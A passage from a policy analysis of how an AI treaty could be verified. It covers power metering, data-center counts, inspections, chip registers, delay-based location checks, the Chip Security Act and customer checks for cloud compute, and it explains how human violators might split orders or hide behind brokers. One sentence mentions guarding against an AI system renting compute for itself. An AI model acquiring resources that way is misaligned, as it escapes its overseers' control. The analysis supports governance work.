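Parshall argues that a power company could notice a much smaller load. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts (kW) at the meter day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power after closing time. Of 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a nearly constant load, with average use above 90% of the peak in a typical month.

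Utilities have found loads this small before. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW and gave lists of suspected cannabis growers to the police. In British Columbia, growers were stealing power, so the utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering local lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

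Investigators can sometimes detect chips switching on without using the customer's own meter. When 16 chips switch on, the load on the local power line jumps by 26 kW. At a substation meter measuring about 1 MW, ordinary daytime changes of 30 to 53 kW can hide the jump, but at night the jump is seven or eight times the background noise.

An idle hall that comes back into use should therefore be easy to spot in electricity records, provided that enough of its chips come back. Suppose the example city's chips are H100s, that each busy one accounts for 1.4 kW, and that each one with power but little work accounts for a quarter of that. The hall has 240 busy chips, 480 nearly idle ones and 240 switched off. If the broker's client then puts all 720 unpaid chips to work, the load changes like this:

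Before: (240 × 1.4) + (480 × 0.35) = 504 kW

After: 960 × 1.4 = 1,344 kW

The 840 kW increase more than doubles the load, which would be obvious from a monthly bill. If the client used only 16 of the switched-off chips, the load would rise by about 5%, and the power company might attribute that to warm weather. Large-scale training would be much easier to notice. The 2,100 H100s that could perform 10^25 operations in four and a half months would add about 3 MW, and the 21,000 needed to perform 10^26 in the same time would add 29 MW.

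The meaning of such a rise is less clear, because the city built the hall intending to fill it, and an ordinary customer would cause the same jump as a secret one. The pattern of power use might show what kind of work the hall is doing, though not who the customer is. Parshall cites research that distinguished training from inference at a data center's meter, but Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult when a government is trying to defeat it.

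Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall about power records. They point out that a steady 100 kW does not stand out among mid-sized businesses, and that a steady 1 MW could be a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Parshall has the better case for a country policing itself, because the method uses how the load varies over time as well as its size, and utilities have already done something similar. But the method depends on trustworthy data. An American inspector would need records from a Chinese power company, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

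Parshall also leaves out chips inside declared data centers, which include idle computing centers, on the assumption that a treaty would have inspectors watching them.

### How many buildings could hide a thousand chips

A data center is good cover for a small cluster because a large, steady load is normal there. Parshall assumes that a host needs an average load at least five times that of the cluster it hides, so hiding 1,000 H100s would require a host that draws about 7 MW on average. By that measure, any data center drawing 10 MW could hide them.

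Scher and Thiergart put the number of data centers worldwide above 10 MW at about 500. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which gave a 70% confidence range of 335 to 1,325. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the study probably undercounted Chinese sites. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that China alone had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, although some of those may have been under 10 MW.

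The figure of 500 facilities above 10 MW is probably far too low for 2026. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 5,000 facilities outside China, totaling about 87,000 MW, and more than 1,000 inside it, totaling over 24,000 MW. If only 500 of these were above 10 MW, they would have to average at least 112 MW each, even if all the others had 10 MW. An average that high seems unlikely.

Outside measurement of China's data centers was poor at first but has improved a great deal. Published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues explain that the biggest tenant, ByteDance, files no public accounts, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most of the sources are in Chinese. Their count lists each building with its construction date and tenants, so analysts can now debate a particular hall instead of a national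 total.

The count is less informative about small subsidized centers. Its average Chinese facility has about 24 MW, 17 times the load of 1,000 H100s. Everlyn and colleagues plan to add AI capacity to the count in later updates. Few outsiders can check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it, while Epoch AI publishes its method but gives little detail on how to read the images.

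### Tenders, permits and suppliers

For a small Chinese center, paperwork is better evidence than satellite images. A tender may give the brand and number of chips, which the images can't show. But a tender records only a plan, and many of the projects never went ahead. A center that did open may have bought only some of the planned hardware.

American permits have similar limits. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate the site's peak load, but warns that some sites, including a growing number of the largest, install much less backup power than they use.

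Equipment suppliers know what they delivered. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so the companies that make those parts might help reveal a hidden site. However, a record of chiller sales, like a photograph of the chillers, shows only that somebody equipped a building, perhaps years before any chips arrived.

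Chip sales records are more useful for judging an idle hall, because they include chips that were never switched on. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Even a complete list of owners would not show which building each chip was in, and a city-owned company may have several buildings.

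### What an inspector would find

An inspector can tell in minutes whether a hall contains chips, which satellites and meters leave uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies heavily on inspections for this reason. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rate how useful each method of checking other countries is at different cluster sizes. They rate satellites very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents but only somewhat useful at 1,000. Power monitoring is very useful at 10,000 but has no rating at 1,000, while inspections remain very useful down to 100. Under the plan, authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 within ten days of the treaty taking effect, and every cluster above 100 within 100 days.

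Parshall estimated how many random inspections it might take to find hidden clusters in the United States. Someone hiding clusters of 16 H100s in ordinary businesses would need about 131 of them to perform 10^26 operations within two years, and about 235,000 sites are large enough to hide one. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 clusters, which are harder to find by chance, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000. These estimates assume that inspectors always find the cluster when they visit a site that has one.

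The same reasoning suggests that China's computing centers would be cheap to inspect. If 10 out of 500 centers were secretly contributing to a training run, the number of visits for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them would be:

500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 130

Inspectors who reach a center that is breaking the rules may still miss the violation, though. Parshall's inspectors succeed by finding AI chips where there should be none. Inspectors at a computing center expect chips, so they would have to recognize a forbidden job running on permitted machines. If the tenant paused the job before they arrived, they would find the hall idle, as the owner had declared.

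Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting data centers during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it checks nuclear facilities against their plans. This could help with the computing centers China is still building, but it is too late for the hundreds already open.

### Whether to search for sites at all

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification should concentrate on chips, because no one can count on finding every site that matters. They argue that a government that needs 100,000 H100s for a training run could divide them among 20 sites of 5,000, and could afford to do so even if it raised the cost of the run by 30%. Each site would draw only about 6 MW, which hundreds of existing data centers could supply, and from outside the chips would look much like other servers. The search also gets harder every year, because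 chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before.

They add that a search for data centers would mostly find ones that aren't used for AI. AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use when they wrote, and some of the other sites run classified government networks that no country will want to open to inspectors. By contrast, a handful of factories make all the advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to be difficult, and to fail before other kinds of enforcement do as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

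Scher and Thiergart worry about sites that nobody can find, so their argument doesn't quite fit idle centers, which Chinese cities advertise. The conclusion still holds, because finding an idle center reveals little about how it is used. A government might even prefer a known but underused center to a hidden one, since it could start secret work there without construction that satellites could photograph.

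Tracking chips has weaknesses too. Many of the idle chips are Chinese-made, so the best records of them are in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend monitoring construction as well as chips. They also think monitoring data centers may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as in domestic regulation.

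Baker and colleagues would not rely on either approach alone. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They treat satellite images, open sources, supplier information and site inspections as supplements, because a determined violator could evade them. Evasion is still expensive and risky. Building a data center underground, for example, takes more money and more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

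A violator who uses an idle center has no building to hide, and so avoids most of that burden. The layers that depend on people also seem weaker at an idle center. A remote tenant may need only a few technicians on site, and they might not know what the machines are running. The regime is also meant for developers who use thousands of chips for months, so it might not cover the example city's 960 chips unless inspectors could show that they were part of something larger.

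The sensors are more promising. Baker and colleagues caution that the technical layers need much more research, partly because it is hard to tell from outside exactly what a busy chip is doing. Confirming that a chip is idle should be much easier. The draft treaty uses this difference by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and the inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off. A busy cloud company would fight such a demand, but a city with 720 unpaid chips would lose little until a customer appeared. The draft also suggests that governments buy chips or subsidize owners who move them to monitored sites, and a city in debt would probably take the money.

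## Tracking who buys, resells and rents compute

An inspector who finds a hall full of chips still has to learn who owns them and who is using them, and both can change several times before a chip wears out. Officials could track chips through a register of owners, location checks on the chips themselves, know-your-customer (KYC) checks on renters, or the records that lenders, insurers, auctioneers and courts keep. Those records already exist, though nobody keeps them to monitor AI. The other three methods are only proposed or partly in place.

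| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of owners | Maker, seller and buyer, to a government or international body | Serial number, owner, address | Every data center chip, or every cluster above a set size | Owners who don't report a sale |
| Location checks | Chip owners, auditors or software on the chip, to the maker or a government | The chip's country or rough area | Every exported chip | Chips that are switched off or offline |
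| KYC checks | Compute provider, to a government | The customer, its owners, the size of the rental | A set amount of compute | Split orders and brokers |
| Financial records | Borrower to lender and insurer, bankrupt company to court | Equipment, value, address, sometimes the buyer | Usually none | Vague descriptions and private sales |

Suppose a neocloud in Texas borrows money to buy 250 servers containing 2,000 H100s, then stops repaying the loan in 2027. The lender auctions the used servers to a newly formed trading company in Osaka, which ships them to a rented hall there and leases them all to a local cloud operator. The operator sublets 700 chips to a games company headquartered in Shanghai, 700 to a Singapore broker secretly acting for the same games company, and 600 to a Japanese drug company.

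### The loan and the auction

A lender that accepts servers as collateral usually wants a list of them, their address and proof of insurance. In the United States, it also files a public notice with a state office, naming the borrower and the collateral. Anyone can search these notices, but a lender may describe the collateral only as "all assets". A notice also lapses after five years unless the lender renews it. Officials who searched the notices would learn that the Texas neocloud had borrowed from a particular fund, but they probably wouldn't learn about the 2,000 H100s.

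A data center's insurer knows where the equipment is and what it is worth. That could help monitor idle sites, because an owner who installs chips in an empty hall will normally raise the insured value. But the insurer has little reason to ask who rents the chips. Rental marketplaces know their account holders, although the price indexes built from their trades record only prices.

The records of the sale depend on whether the lender or the neocloud acts first after the default. American law generally lets a lender seize and sell collateral without going to court if it notifies the borrower and sells in a commercially reasonable way. The auctioneer then has a record of the buyer's name and payment, but the public may never hear of the sale. If the neocloud files for bankruptcy first, the lender has to stop. The company must list its assets, and a judge must approve a sale of this kind after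 creditors have had a chance to object. The court's order will usually name the buyer.

Banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Since 2022, FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have also asked them to watch for payments that look like export-control evasion. Private credit funds, which also lend against chips, generally don't have to report suspicious transactions. If a new company in Osaka paid tens of millions of dollars for used servers, a bank might find the payment suspicious or might see it as an ordinary purchase.

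People who handle the sale may notice more than the bank does. A proposed law, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay them to report export violations. They would receive 10% to 30% of the fines, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. An auction clerk would earn at least $2 million from a $20 million fine. In the invented case, nobody has broken a law yet, so the clerk has no violation to report.

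Lenders would have good reason to object to giving officials routine access to whole loan files, which contain business secrets. A narrower rule could require them to report only sales of repossessed chips above a certain quantity, including the serial numbers and the buyer, which they already have.

### Registering the new owner

A chip register would work much like a vehicle register. The maker would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer. For every later sale, the seller would have to record the sale and the buyer would have to confirm it. The register would then list the Osaka company as the owner of the lot, whether or not a court had approved the auction.

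The closest proposal before Congress is an optional record in the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill against chip smuggling introduced in May 2025. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version to the House's annual defense bill. It would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end-user of every controlled data center chip sent abroad, with no minimum quantity. The department could demand this information from anyone involved in making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

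The amendment doesn't define "end-user", so the record might name the Osaka trading company, the cloud operator or the operator's customers. It also doesn't instruct the department to apply any of the bill's requirements to chips inside the United States. The Texas auction would therefore not appear in the record until the servers left the country.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because inspectors could use it to verify a future treaty. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument is sound. Without the record, inspectors would have to start by tracing chips that had been changing hands for years.

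The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them in monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside these buildings. With 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, an owner could reach 10^22 operations without approval in 18 days, but reaching 10^24 would take almost five years.

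Under this plan, the Osaka company could buy the lot but would have to install it in a monitored hall. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips, because reliable ways to check a chip's activity remotely still need development. They would start by checking whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

One problem with tracking chips is that people have already bought millions of them without registering them. Scher and colleagues would look for those chips using compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work. This should work well for large companies, whose accounts can be checked against other records, but it will work worst for smuggled chips, whose owners have the strongest reason not to report them.

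The US aircraft register gives some idea of how reliably owners report changes. Like AI servers, aircraft are expensive, carry serial numbers and pass between lenders, lessors and buyers in different countries. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that about a third of the register's 357,000 records were inaccurate, often because owners had not reported a sale, a scrapped plane or a new address. It responded by making registrations expire every three years, which Congress later extended to seven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the FAA still mostly took applicants' word for who they were. Owners could also conceal their identities through trusts and shell companies, much as a renter of compute can through a broker.

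A chip register would be harder to enforce than the aircraft register, because flying an unregistered plane is illegal and hard to do discreetly, while a chip will run whether or not anyone has recorded its sale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU. Officials or software would verify the license before the chip could connect.

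An operating license would make a register less likely to drive trade to unregistered sellers, since a chip bought from one might not work. But whoever grants permission for a chip to run can also refuse it, so foreign buyers would be giving the US government, or a company under its orders, a way to shut down their data centers.

Even a register without that power would reveal to Washington who owns much of the world's AI hardware, which China and some American allies would resent. Countries could avoid this by keeping their own registers, as they do for aircraft. The Chicago Convention of 1944 bars an aircraft from being on two registers at once, so the old country has to cancel its entry before the new one adds its own. Under a similar rule for chips, the Osaka lot would go on a Japanese register, and no government would have to hand over its whole list. Under the agreement that Scher and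 colleagues propose, the United States and China would instead share control, and each would run its own checks on the other. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### The move to Osaka

Once the lot leaves Texas, a location check could confirm that it reached Japan and stayed there. The usual proposal relies on how long a signal takes. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

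maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Osaka gets a valid reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, so a reply from there would take at least 13.6 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Delaying it only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

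The method protects privacy fairly well, because the server receives the delay and the signature but no information about the tenant's work. It is less precise near borders. For example, a 2-millisecond delay measured from a landmark in Hanoi could not rule out a site in southern China. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could also make another machine respond in its place.

A chip that is switched off can't reply to a location check. In the example city, 240 of the 960 chips have no power, and nobody could distinguish them remotely from chips that were broken or in another country. A location system would need a separate procedure for unpowered chips, such as an inspection or a sworn statement from the owner.

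### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Alphabet already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centers, according to a Reuters report based on two sources and cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already had much of what a tracking system needs.

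In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites. The software runs on the customer's machines and converts network data into map coordinates, according to the investor site Parameter. It is more useful to owners worried about theft than to officials who suspect an owner of hiding chips, because it is voluntary and that owner could choose not to install it.

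Nvidia has said little in public about whether such tools could stop smuggling, but Foster says that its representatives responded to the bill's requirements in private with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

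Industry groups want developers to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. It also says working prototypes exist on H100s. Those prototypes don't show how accurate the checks would be against a hostile owner. Neither does Alphabet's system, because Alphabet controls both its chips and its buildings. A trial wouldn't have to be global to provide much better evidence. Hired attackers could try to fake the location of chips in several countries.

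The bill leaves room for other methods. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department could accept:

- periodic audits at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- replies to a landmark server
- any other mechanism that gives officials enough confidence

The department could ask for different mechanisms in different regions, so an American cloud company might only have to sign a statement while the new trading company in Osaka had to accept pings. The department would not have to require physical changes to chips, so owners of older hardware could probably comply through a software or firmware update. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would cover the used H100s from Texas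 when they left the United States, but not chips already abroad that stayed with the same owner and user.

Rehman worries that an owner who knows when a "periodic" audit is coming could move incriminating equipment before the auditor arrives. Advance notice would also let a smuggler bring chips back for a day. The deadlines have also grown longer. The original Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require license holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. Huizenga's version allows a year for the first mechanisms. It allows two years to assess stronger ones and two more to require them, so a law passed in December 2026 might not bring in the stronger mechanisms until late 2030.

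The text that a House committee approved in March 2026 would have required companies to report failed location checks to BIS. Under Huizenga's June text, the final rule "may" include that requirement. A location system that nobody has to act on would be of little use, especially since, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, BIS has very few resources to investigate smuggling by itself.

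The bill has broad political support. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists a committee vote of 42 to 0. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have endorsed it, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though such companies might expect new business from it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported plans to add it to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, along with two other measures aimed at China. One would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and the other would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip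 Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The defense bill had not become law by early December, and its final text may differ from Huizenga's bill.

### China's objections

The Chinese government objects to the whole package. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its reaction to the July plans. It had already objected to tracking in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

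Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches or software that stops chips from working outside a permitted area. Chinese officials may not be reassured, because Congress can change the law and outsiders would have trouble checking what a firmware update does. Their distrust could also make tracking less useful. If China tells companies to avoid chips that respond to an American server, more companies will use Chinese chips that no American system tracks.

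A location check on the invented lot, however, would work correctly and find nothing wrong, because the chips are in Osaka, where the paperwork says they should be. The games company in Shanghai uses them over the internet.

### Three customers or two

Only the cloud operator can tell when two of its customers are really the same customer. The idea of requiring cloud companies to check their customers for AI oversight owes much to Egan and Heim, who set out a detailed scheme in October 2023. They took the idea from banking, where firms must identify their customers and the people who own or control them.

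The scheme would apply to customers whose total use passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the number of operations that had gone into the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. A provider could work out each customer's total from its own billing records. Customers approaching the threshold would have to give the provider:

- proof that the company exists, with its registered address and the names of its directors
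- the identity of everyone who owns at least 25% of it or otherwise controls it
- a general description of what they want the compute for
- where relevant, details of anyone to whom they sublet it

The provider would check these answers against government records, monitor for changes in use, and record the large rentals it granted or refused. It would report customers to the Commerce Department only if they matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to make sure each customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly to stop an AI system from renting compute for itself.

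Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider can see little of the work itself. Customers can lie about what the work is for, and some cloud services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. The provider can get some indication of whether a customer is training a model or running one from the number of chips, how they are networked and the hours of use. Egan and Heim left large-scale use of finished models outside the scheme, although idle centers can do that work most easily.

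Officials have since adopted parts of the idea. The identity checks the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect, but the US rule of January 2026 on H200 sales requires KYC procedures in Chinese data centers, and the November remote-access rule calls for due diligence on customers' owners. Egan and Heim noted that the Treasury was about to start collecting the names of the people who control American companies, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider therefore can't count on that database to find out who controls an American shell company.

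The threshold matters a great deal for the Osaka lot. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to outside estimates. The table below assumes that chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| Threshold | One order of 700 H100s | Both orders, 1,400 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 | 827 days to reach it | 413 days |
| US remote-access rule, 12 million TPP | 92% of the limit | 185% of the limit |
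| Draft treaty's approval requirement, 10^22 | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Draft treaty's ban, 10^24 | 41 days | 21 days |

Under the 2023 proposal, the games company could rent all 1,400 chips in its own name for a year and stay below the suggested threshold. The remote-access rule is stricter, and the two orders together would exceed its limit. But the second order is in the broker's name, so each order appears to be just under the limit.

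### Splitting orders, and what checks would cost

Banks have long dealt with the equivalent of split orders. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, and customers responded by breaking up their deposits. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting and evasion both rose sharply after that.

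A cloud operator may be better placed than a bank to catch a customer who splits an order. If the games company trains one model on both blocks of chips, the blocks have to exchange data over the operator's network, and constant traffic between two supposedly unrelated customers would look suspicious. The operator loses this clue if the games company uses each block for separate work or places the second order with another provider. Providers would then have to compare customer lists, which Egan and Heim recommend, though they warn that antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Sharing lists would also reduce customers' privacy, since a company may not want its cloud provider's rivals to know how much compute it rents.

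The cost of the checks is a weaker objection. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but they have to check enormous numbers of customers, while the Osaka operator has only three. At the October 2026 index price of $2.74 an hour, it would earn about $48 million a year from a fully rented lot and could afford a lawyer to examine each lease. The checks would be a much greater burden for a marketplace with thousands of customers who each rent one server for an afternoon. A high threshold for checks spares the marketplace most of the work, but also lets someone assemble a large amount of compute from many small rentals.

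### Where the trail breaks

Suppose that every instrument is in force and that the companies comply, except for the broker's silence about its client. Officials could learn the following:

| Stage | Register of owners | Location checks | KYC checks | Financial records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan in Texas | The neocloud owns the lot | Nothing, as the bill exempts chips in the US | The neocloud's large customers | The lender's list and the insurer's address |
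| Default and auction | The Osaka company owns it | Nothing | Nothing | An auctioneer's invoice or a public court order |
| Move to Japan | The new address, if the two countries share entries | The chips are near Osaka | Nothing | A new insurance policy, probably with another company |
| Lease to the operator | No change of owner | No change | The operator's identity | The lease and rent payments |
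| Subletting | No change of owner | No change | Two companies and a broker | Invoices to the same three names |

Even when every other tracking step works, the operator cannot tell who a broker's clients are. A rule requiring brokers to name their clients to the operator would fix this, provided that the operator also added up the chips used by each ultimate customer. A broker might still lie, but network traffic could expose the lie, and lying would be an offense, whereas keeping clients' names confidential is not one now.

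The lot would be harder to track if the lender had sold it in pieces. 125 buyers could each take two servers, or 16 H100s, and stay within the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. The register would then depend on 125 buyers to report honestly, and each loan, insurance policy or lease would cover only a tiny part of the lot. Somebody could later reassemble the lot through 125 small purchases. If the buyers reported none of those sales, location checks could still show the chips gathering at one address, but the checks would have to be precise to within a building, and delay measurements are not.

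Nearly all of these measures would miss Chinese-made chips. No American register or landmark server covers a data hall of Huawei chips in western China, and Chinese companies provide its loans and insurance.
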